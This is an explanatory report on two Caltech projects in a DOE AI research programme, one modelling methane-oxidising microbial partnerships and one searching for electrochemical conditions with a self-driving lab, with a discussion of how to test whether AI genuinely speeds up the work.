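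*Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile* (Prabakaran and Bromberg, 2025) examined 11,444 proteins that are probably more like those in ANME. They came from environmental DNA, and each was less than 30% identical to any sequence in a large reference database. Their functions were unknown, so the study tested whether each annotation tool gave similar labels to pairs of proteins that probably share a function. A tool that always rated such pairs as more alike than other pairs would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The best annotation tool scored 0.68, while comparing the raw numbers from a protein language model scored 0.71.

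Those scores are rough. Prabakaran and Bromberg inferred the matching pairs, some of which may be wrong, from predicted structures and a neural network, and they scored each tool only on the proteins it could label. Still, they found that most tools could detect a shared function only when the proteins were related, and the deep learning tools had trouble too.

A tool can also give a confident answer that makes no biological sense. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked one AI tool's predictions for 453 *E. coli* proteins that researchers had listed as having no known function:

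| Result of the check | Proteins | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, though sometimes less precise than existing labels | 166 | 37% |
| Inconsistent with existing evidence | 245 | 54% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |

Only three of the 166 correct predictions were new to the main protein database. The tool wrongly labelled one protein as an enzyme for making mycothiol, a molecule that *E. coli* doesn't make. It also wrongly labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common kind of signalling protein, although none resembles one. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the tool defaults to labels that were common in its training data when it has little other information.

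Annotation tools are improving. *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) reports that entries in the latest round of a long-running contest beat all earlier methods, partly because of language models and predicted structures and partly because of the growing number of experimental results. The contest is a fair test because entrants submit their predictions before the experimental results used to score them reach the databases.

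*LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned this three-yearly contest into a continuous one. Its first test set has 7,401 proteins for which databases added experimental evidence between September 2025 and March 2026. *PROTEA fullgo* (Pérez Canales) reports the leading overall result. On proteins with no earlier experimental evidence, the system scored 0.477 out of 1, compared with 0.412 for its similarity search alone. So AI adds something to the older method, but the best system is still far from a perfect score.

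Tests based on EC numbers leave out the most important proteins in ANME. An EC number describes a reaction that an enzyme speeds up, but the cytochromes that probably carry electrons out of the cell mainly pass electrons along, and such carriers usually have no EC number. Software can easily recognise a cytochrome with many haems, because each haem attaches at a short, distinctive pattern of amino acids. It is much harder to tell whether that cytochrome carries electrons through the cell's coat or does something else. A pipeline could therefore score well on enzymes and still miss the electron transfer that the partnership depends on.

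### From gene functions to a metabolic model

Caltech has not said how Henry will model the microbes' metabolism. Henry led the development of ModelSEED, software that builds metabolic models from annotated genomes, and has worked on KBase, the Department of Energy's online platform for biological data and analysis. The team will probably use both.

ModelSEED builds a model in roughly four steps:

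1. It matches each annotated gene to one or more reactions in a database.
2. It records which genes each reaction needs, since some enzymes consist of several proteins.
3. It adds an artificial "biomass" reaction, which lists the ingredients of a new cell in the right proportions.
4. It fills gaps by adding reactions from the database until the model can make every ingredient from a plausible food supply.

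The first step requires more detail than an EC number gives. *A Two-Stage ESM-Based Machine Learning Pipeline* notes that two enzymes with the same number may act on different molecules or need different helper molecules. In ANME, these helpers include the cell's internal electron carriers, so choosing the wrong carrier could send the electrons down the wrong path. DOE (2025), in a report on KBase, says that annotation pipelines often give conflicting or incomplete results for less-studied microbes. KBase is developing its own AI agent to assign gene functions, and the Caltech team could use it alongside Dayhoff's pipeline.

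In 2010, Henry and colleagues used ModelSEED to build models of 130 bacteria and compared 22 of them with laboratory data on which foods the bacteria could use and which genes they could not live without. On average, the models were right 66% of the time at first and 87% after the researchers adjusted them. Such data are largely missing for ANME, so the 66% figure is more relevant to them. Even that may be too high for organisms so unlike ordinary laboratory bacteria.

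Once the model exists, flux balance analysis predicts how fast each reaction runs. The rate of a reaction is its flux. The method looks for the set of fluxes that does the following:

maximise c · v, subject to S v = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u

Here v is the list of fluxes, and c gives the weight of each one in the goal, which is usually growth. S is a table of how much of each substance every reaction makes or uses. Setting S v to zero means nothing inside the cells builds up or runs out. l and u are the lowest and highest values each flux can take.

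A made-up example with two organisms shows how this works. An archaeon can oxidise up to 10 units of methane an hour, and each unit releases 8 electrons. A bacterium uses 8 electrons to reduce each unit of sulfate. The link between the two organisms can carry only 40 electrons an hour. Methane and sulfate come from outside in ample supply, so the table S has to balance only the electrons:

| | Methane oxidation (v₁) | Electron transfer (v₂) | Sulfate reduction (v₃) |
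|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons in the archaeon | +8 | −1 | 0 |
| Electrons in the bacterium | 0 | +1 | −8 |
| Highest flux per hour | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The first row requires v₂ = 8v₁, and the second requires v₂ = 8v₃. The goal here is to oxidise as much methane as possible. At full capacity, the archaeon would release 80 electrons an hour, but the link can carry only 40, which limits the community to 5 units of methane and 5 of sulfate an hour.

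Only the combined model gives 5, because the number comes from the link between the two organisms' models, which makes it an emergent phenotype. Alone, the archaeon's model predicts no methane oxidation because nothing takes up the archaeon's electrons, and the bacterium's model predicts no sulfate reduction unless the bacterium has another source of electrons.

Suppose the annotation software fails to recognise the protein that exports electrons but annotates every other gene correctly. The model then has no reaction for electron transfer, so v₂ must be zero, and so must the other two fluxes. The model predicts that the community does nothing, although the real one is still oxidising 5 units of methane an hour.

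Gap filling might detect that the modelled community cannot live and add a reaction to fix this. But the software chooses from known reactions, and it could easily add the export of hydrogen, which many other microbes use to pass electrons to a partner. If the new reaction had no limit, the model would predict 10 units of methane an hour. It would correctly predict that the community is alive, but get the rate and the electron carrier wrong. Since hydrogen is not the main carrier for ANME, a modeller would have to block this repair by hand.

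Flux balance analysis describes a steady state, but Caltech wants dynamic models. Modellers often handle change over time by repeating the calculation every few minutes of simulated time. They set the limits from the chemicals present, calculate the fluxes, and work out how the chemicals will have changed by the next step. The basic method also counts atoms and electrons without checking whether a reaction yields enough energy to keep a cell alive, which is a serious omission for ANME because they live on very little energy.

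### Adding distance and surroundings

Meile's models include both energy and space. Caltech doesn't say which of them the team will use, but the two on ANME consortia that Meile wrote with Orphan are reaction-transport models. These calculate how fast the cells' reactions run and how fast chemicals diffuse in and out at every point in a consortium. The first, from 2019, showed that direct electron transfer could support the rates and patterns of activity that researchers had measured, but it left out the voltage that electrons lose as they travel.

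In the second model, from 2021, He and colleagues added two such losses. Activation loss is the voltage needed to move electrons between a cell and the conducting material around it. Ohmic loss is the voltage needed to push them through that material, and it grows with distance, as it does along a wire. The voltage left for a cell is:

η = η(reaction) − η(activation) − η(ohmic)

The model slows a cell down as this voltage approaches the minimum the cell needs to store energy, about 13 millivolts. It does so by multiplying the cell's rate by a factor F_T:

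F_T = 1 − exp(−8F(η − 0.013) / RT)

In this formula, F is the Faraday constant, R the gas constant, T the temperature and 8 the number of electrons from each methane molecule. If η falls below the minimum, F_T is zero and the cell stops. The reaction supplied each partner with about 36 millivolts in the model, so a few millivolts make a large difference:

| Voltage lost | Voltage left | F_T at 4 °C |
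|---|---|---|
| 13 millivolts | 23 millivolts | 0.96 |
| 20 millivolts | 16 millivolts | 0.60 |
| 23 millivolts | just under 13 millivolts | 0 |

The F_T values are calculated from the model's published figures. The first row shows the largest activation loss, which occurs where the two partners meet, and the last shows the largest total loss.

To test the model, the researchers needed a consortium in which some cells were far from any partner. They found one more than 50 micrometres across in sediment from 1,811 metres down, off Costa Rica. They fed it labelled nitrogen for seven days and measured the activity of individual cells as in the 2015 experiment. The bacteria formed a crescent around part of the archaeal core, leaving some archaea near the surface but far from the bacteria. These archaea were the least active, so distance from a partner mattered more than a shortage of methane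 from outside, which would have left archaea at the surface active.

He and colleagues tuned the model's rate constants to match this consortium. Modelled activity fell about 10% more steeply with distance than measured activity did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Distance explained 69% of the variation among the archaea but only 27% among the bacteria.

The model also matched a much smaller consortium, 5 micrometres in radius, from the team's 2015 experiment, without any change to the rate constants. This is encouraging, but the test wasn't completely independent, because the researchers had set the share of electrons that travel directly to the value that best fit consortia of different sizes. That value was 92.5%, with a diffusing molecule carrying the other 7.5%.

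Several predictions follow from the fitted model:

- Bacteria can stay active up to about 30 micrometres from the archaea, but lose more than 70% of their activity by 15 micrometres. Archaea lose as much by 30 micrometres.
- Activation loss matters most within about 8 micrometres of a partner, and ohmic loss beyond that.
- If less than about 90% of the electrons travel directly, the diffusing molecule builds up and methane oxidation stops. If all of them do, the bacteria run short of energy.
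- Large consortia should either mix their two kinds of cell more thoroughly or split up.

These predictions explain why the 2015 study found so little effect of distance. Most of its consortia were too small to show one. The predictions also add to the meaning of an emergent phenotype, because a cell's activity depends partly on its position, which neither organism's genome encodes.

The distances may be shorter in nature. The researchers supplied plenty of methane, and 36 millivolts for each partner, or 72 in total, is more than the 30 to 50 the two would normally share. With less voltage available, cells might have to stay closer together, although slower cells would also lose less of it.

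The surrounding seawater can also loosen the link between the partners. In the model, He and colleagues used formate as the diffusing molecule, mainly for convenience, and varied its concentration in the seawater. Raising the concentration from 1 to 15 micromoles per litre made the outermost bacteria much more active and hardly affected the archaea. Above 15, methane oxidation could become unfavourable. Measurements in marine sediments range from less than 0.4 to almost 60, so the model predicts that the same two organisms could behave differently from site to site.

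None of this earlier modelling used AI. Caltech hasn't said what AI would add, but the most obvious use would be to estimate the model's many unknown parameters, or to approximate the metabolic models with something fast enough to run at thousands of points in space.

### Where the chain could fail

The DOE Office of Science wants AI that can "reason about long causal chains under uncertainty", and this project involves such a chain, in which small early errors can accumulate. If each of ten enzymes in a pathway had a 92% chance of being labelled correctly, and the errors were independent, all ten labels would be right only 43% of the time.

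The later steps can catch some of these errors. A mycothiol enzyme in an organism with no other mycothiol genes would stand out in a metabolic model because its reaction wouldn't connect to any others. The team could also keep several possible functions for each uncertain gene, build a model for each combination, and report how much the predictions differ. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found another warning sign in their AI tool's wrong answers, which didn't depend much on any part of the protein's sequence. Its correct answers usually depended strongly on a few amino acids.

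Checks against known biology work less well for unusual organisms. Software could mistake ANME for methane producers, for example, because ANME use the same pathway in reverse. But that pathway is now well understood, so the biggest risk is in the electron-transfer proteins, where the team has decades of experience. *Predicting Functional Diversity Within Enzyme Families* describes broad labels as very useful for predicting what a whole community can do, even when they don't identify an enzyme's exact role.

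A harder problem is that very different models can fit the same data. In the worked example, suppose the archaeon could send electrons either directly or by formate, with a combined limit of 40. Any split between the two would give 5 units of methane, so measuring methane could not show which split was right. The published model has the same weakness. It gave nearly the same results whether an electric field or a difference in the concentration of charged carriers drove the electrons. Changing the cells' rate constants also affected the pattern of activity in much the same way as changing the number of electrical connections between the cells.

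To settle this, the team needs to measure something on which the models differ, such as the conductivity itself, rather than collect more data of the same kind. The 2021 model used a conductivity value taken from other microbes, within a range that spans a factor of 1,000. In that model, reducing the conductivity tenfold drastically reduced activity, and increasing it tenfold removed the effect of distance. The 2025 measurements by Yu and colleagues don't supply the missing value because they aren't corrected for sample thickness. Nobody has counted the connections either, and the 2021 model uses 64 per cell, from a possible range of 1 to 1,000.

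There is also little data for training AI. According to Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, less than 0.1% of known protein sequences have experimental evidence of their function, and few of those are likely to come from organisms like ANME. Measurements of whole consortia are scarcer still. Even the 2015 study covered only 62, and cells in the same consortium share the same surroundings, so they are not fully independent data points. He and colleagues also had to assume how much new cell material each unit of methane supports in order to convert nitrogen uptake into methane consumption, and published values for archaea differ more than threefold.

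The AI doesn't have to learn everything from these consortia. A protein language model learns from millions of sequences before it is given any ANME proteins. The equations for diffusion and electrical resistance need no training, which leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. Including physics greatly improved predictions in the electrode study by Grega and colleagues, which had only 30 designs to learn from. But physics helps only if the equations include the right processes, and for ANME the researchers still don't know which protein conducts the electrons.

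## What would show that AI helped

The Department of Energy's term for the gain it hopes to get from AI is "AI advantage". Every Phase I team must assess it quantitatively, but the department left much of the definition to the teams. In the call for applications, the DOE Office of Science explained the idea by listing results that could count as success:

- better predictions, or more scientific insight, from well-prepared data
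- a tighter link between data and the experiments that test hypotheses
- new models, with an analysis of how much they speed up discovery
- evidence that performance improves as the team adds data or computing power
- faster or better experimental work, for example through automation
- any other measure the team proposes

The list includes no minimum gain and no standard comparison. Some of the items don't depend on AI. For example, in 2024, when people still chose all its tests, the refinery's testing instrument, the autoGDE, already assembled cells far faster than a person could.

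Each team's application had to include about half a page of "decision gate metrics" that the Department of Energy could use to judge its progress. The department suggested measuring how performance improves with more data or computing power. That would show that an algorithm learns, but not that it chooses better experiments than a chemist, who also learns. Applicants also had to explain why AI was more promising than other solutions, which is a weaker requirement than testing AI against those solutions. Caltech has not announced either team's metrics, so outsiders can only work out what a fair test would look like.

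### The six-month review and Phase II

About six months into each award, the department will make a "go/no-go" decision. A "go" makes the team eligible for a Phase II award but doesn't guarantee one. A team can ask to postpone the review by up to three months to finish its experiments.

Phase II lasts three years, and the Department of Energy estimates its awards at $6 million to $15 million, or 12 to 20 times as much as Phase I. The 12 Phase II awards announced in October average about $13 million. None of them can have been a promotion for a July winner, because the July projects were all less than three months old.

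A project could show a real AI advantage and still end after Phase I. The department expects only "a small fraction" of Phase I teams to win Phase II awards, and the other projects will end. This is unsurprising given the cost. If one in ten of the 277 Phase I projects from July advanced, their awards would total $168 million to $420 million, and that money depends on future decisions by Congress.

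A project could also continue in another form, because a Phase II team may combine several Phase I teams, drop members or add new ones. Phase II requires a team to include a national laboratory and a company, and both Caltech teams already do.

### The December deadline

Phase I teams must apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, before any of them can reach the review. The department has said that reviews will take place no earlier than six months after an award starts, so even a project that started on the day of selection could not be reviewed until 22 January 2027. One that started on 1 October would reach its review on 1 April 2027, or on 1 July with the full extension, when its nine months would end.

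The delay in selecting projects made this problem worse but did not create it. If work had started on 1 July, as the department hoped, the earliest review would still have come two weeks after the deadline. The department may have meant to consider the application and the review together, since the call lets Phase I project leaders apply for Phase II during the review process. But the DOE Office of Science told applicants that Phase II proposals need preliminary results showing that AI has improved the work. A team that started on 1 October would have 11 weeks to produce them.

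The deadline is probably still 17 December, although the evidence is a few months old. The Department of Energy's Office of Science still gave that date in its official listing on 28 August, five weeks after the selections. The department's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), a listing updated on 7 October, links to the April version of the call, which suggests that no newer one existed then. The department allows late applications, though it may reject them unread, and it plans another competition in the 2027 fiscal year.

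### A fair test for the refinery

A fair test would fix a target in advance and count how many experiments the AI needs to reach it. The target might be 70% faradaic efficiency for ethylene at 200 mA/cm², below a set voltage. The team would then compare four ways of choosing experiments:

- LILA's algorithm chooses each test.
- Expert chemists choose each test, with access to the same results as the algorithm.
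- A computer picks each test at random.
- A standard experimental design sets all the tests in advance. One such design, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each variable's range into equal steps and uses each step once, so that the tests cover the whole range.

All four searches should use the same instrument and the same ranges of gases, electrolytes and voltages. Otherwise the AI would get credit for the speed of the automation, which accounted for most of the estimated gain in the propylene search by Edward Sargent's group.

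Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, define the acceleration factor as the number of experiments that the reference method needs to reach the target, divided by the number that the algorithm needs:

Acceleration factor = n(reference) / n(AI)

An acceleration factor means little without its baseline. Suppose that reaching the target takes 400 experiments when they are chosen at random and 50 when the AI chooses them. The acceleration factor is 400 / 50 = 8. If expert chemists take 100 experiments, the AI's factor relative to them is only 2.

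Choosing conditions at random can be harder to beat than it sounds. If F is the share of all possible conditions that fall short of the target, the chance that n random tests all miss it is Fⁿ. If 400 random tests have a 50% chance of reaching the target at least once, F is about 0.9983, so roughly one combination in 580 reaches it. That would be about 17 million of the refinery's 10 billion combinations. The difficulty of the search therefore depends mainly on how rare the good conditions are, rather than on the size of the search space.

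A Latin hypercube needs a different measure, because stopping it early leaves parts of the range untested. The team could let it finish, then compare its best result with the AI's best after the same number of tests. The enhancement factor is the AI's best result divided by the reference method's. If the AI has reached 70% after 50 tests and the Latin hypercube has reached 50%, the factor is 1.4.

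The count should also include the experiments the AI learned from beforehand. Adesiji and colleagues note that published comparisons often leave out the experiments researchers ran while setting up the laboratory. LILA's algorithm will train on existing autoGDE data. If that meant 500 earlier tests, the AI in the example would have used 550 experiments, more than random choice did. Leaving out the earlier tests is reasonable if the data already exist and the experts can study them too, but the team should report how many there were.

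At the autoGDE's estimated 100 tests a day, the AI and random searches in the example would take four or five days. Repeating both five times, to average out luck, would take about 23 days. The team could do that within nine months if people can coat enough electrodes, although searches by experts would take longer.

### The acceleration factors other laboratories report

Adesiji and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of self-driving laboratories and found acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. These examples from the review show how much the factors depend on the task and the comparison:

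| Task | Variables | Reference method | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making conductive metal films at low temperature | 4 | Random choice | 100 |
| Designing tough structures; target is the grid's best result | 4 | Evenly spaced grid | 18 |
| Designing the same structures; target is the algorithm's best result | 4 | Evenly spaced grid | 56 |
| Finding oxygen-releasing catalysts | 6 | Random choice | 5 or 10, depending on the algorithm |
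| Finding a conductive electrolyte | 3 | Random choice | 6 |
| Choosing a synthesis temperature | 1 | Human experts | 1.3 |

The two rows on tough structures come from the same study. Changing only the target tripled the factor, because a harder target usually gives an algorithm's advantage more chance to grow. The refinery team should therefore set its target before seeing any results.

The factor also tends to rise with the number of variables, because random choice works poorly in a large space, while an algorithm can learn which parts to avoid. The refinery probably has about ten variables, so it should benefit from this trend.

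Only two of the 33 factors in the review involve human choices. Both are 1.3, and one compares people with random choice, not with an algorithm. A larger study, which the review describes without giving a factor, compared 50 expert chemists with an algorithm at raising the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. If the refinery behaves similarly, showing that the AI helps will take more than a handful of tests, and a chemist's advice could help at the start.

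Most of the evidence is also indirect. Only seven of the 33 factors come from comparisons that the review classes as physical experiments. The rest come from computer models or from replaying old data, where the algorithm can choose only among tests already done. The typical factor may also overstate the benefit, because only 40% of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues checked made any comparison, and researchers have little reason to publish a disappointing one. Clearer benchmarks were among the main priorities at *ThinkFactory 2025* (2025), an online workshop on self-driving laboratories with more than 50 participants.

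Enhancement factors look much smaller, usually between 1 and 2 when the best results are compared. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), the two best strategies were expected to reach values 1.8 and 2 times as high as random choice after 100 experiments. This measure cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the typical one. If a typical test in the refinery gave 40% ethylene and the best possible gave 80%, no algorithm could score above 2.

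The enhancement factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines as random choice catches up. With ten variables, the peak would come after 100 to 200 experiments, or one to two days of continuous running. A team that reported only the peak would exaggerate the benefit over a longer search.

By these standards, a factor of 8 over random choice would be a respectable but ordinary result for the refinery. A factor of 3 over good chemists would be more impressive, if the target were fixed in advance. The team has the experience to run such a test. Joel Haber and John Gregoire co-wrote the table's study of oxygen-releasing catalysts, which compared algorithms with random choice using measurements of 2,121 compositions.

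### The A-Lab dispute

Counting experiments is useful only if the laboratory identifies its products correctly. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. The A-Lab mixed and heated powders, and its software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

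Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal. The software had matched them to predicted compounds in which each element has its own position. The A-Lab's builders defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

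The robots had worked, so the dispute was mostly about automated analysis. An algorithm that learns from misidentified products will also choose its next experiments badly.

The refinery has an easier problem, because ethylene is a familiar molecule that a mass spectrometer can measure. Carbon monoxide is a greater risk because the 2024 instrument had trouble measuring it. The team could guard against mistakes by checking its best results with another method, such as gas chromatography, and using labelled CO₂ to confirm where the carbon came from. A long run on each of the best electrodes would show whether it lasts.

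### A fair test for the microbial project

The microbial project has to be judged on its predictions. The team could leave some communities or conditions out of the data it uses to build its models, publish predictions for them, and then measure the results. For example, it might predict how fast a community consumes methane when formate in the water rises from 1 to 15 micromoles per litre.

The obvious comparison is with a prediction from a list of genes. One simple rule would be to assume that a new community behaves like the known community with the most similar genes. A skill score could then measure the improvement:

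Skill = 1 − (model's average error / gene list's average error)

If the gene-list predictions were off by 40% on average and the model's by 25%, the skill score would be 1 − 25/40, or about 0.38. A score of zero would mean the model was no improvement on the gene list.

But a gene list is an easy opponent when conditions change, because the genes stay the same and so does the prediction. The non-AI model that He and colleagues published in 2021 already predicts effects of distance and formate. Beating the gene list could therefore show the value of physics rather than AI. Comparing several versions of the model would separate the two:

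| Version | Source of gene functions | Includes the link between partners and their positions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene list | Standard software | No |
| Physical model | Standard software | Yes |
| Physical model with AI | Dayhoff Labs' AI pipeline | Yes |

The improvement from the gene list to the physical model would show how much the modelling helped. Any further improvement in the last version would come from the AI. If the team also uses AI to estimate unknown parameters, it should test that separately by comparing the AI's estimates with those from ordinary fitting.

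The team should leave whole communities out of the training data, not just individual cells, because a model that has seen some of a community's cells can more easily predict the rest. Published results are also a poor test for any AI that may have trained on the papers. Even a correct prediction can be luck when there are few communities. A random guess has a one in six chance of correctly ranking three cultures by conductance, and a one in 120 chance with five.

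### What nine months allow

The microbes grow too slowly for the team to raise new communities from small samples before the review, but it can test existing cultures under new conditions. Measurements with labelled nitrogen can detect growth long before a cell divides, so they took only 7 days in one of Orphan's earlier experiments and 20 in another. At a doubling time of 102 days, a community grows by only about 15% in 20 days. The team could run many bottles at once, each with a different temperature or amount of formate, and still have time for a second round.

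The team will have to build the models mostly from existing data and save the scarce new measurements for testing them. Unpublished data from Orphan's laboratory would be particularly valuable for testing if the people making the predictions have not seen them. The team could also reuse old results by leaving out one community at a time, fitting the model to the others and predicting the one left out. That would be weaker evidence than a new experiment because the researchers already know the answers and may have designed the model around them.

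### Which project relieves the testing bottleneck

AI can speed up one stage of research while another stage still limits the overall pace. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026). On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

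The refinery's AI is supposed to run tests as well as suggest them, which would partly ease this bottleneck. Durability tests and coating electrodes by hand would still be slow, and a faster search could lengthen the queue for durability tests by finding more electrodes worth testing.

The microbial project could make the experimental bottleneck worse. Better annotation and faster models would produce more hypotheses about organisms that are slow to test, and Caltech has announced no plan to automate the experiments. The models could still help if the team uses them to find the few measurements that best distinguish competing explanations. Success would then mean needing fewer experiments to settle a question, such as which protein carries the electrons.

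### Results so far

In their July and August announcements, Caltech and the department described only what the teams plan to do. It is too early for an official verdict on either project, because by early December 2026 each could have had at most four and a half months of funded work, and less if its agreement wasn't signed until autumn.

A paper that either group publishes this winter could easily report work from before the award, as the autoGDE dataset from May does. Results should eventually reach the public, since the department accepted only research whose results the teams may publish. It also planned to prepare a public abstract for each award. But the metrics for the review were in a separate part of the application, so the public may learn whether a team advanced without learning what it had promised to show.
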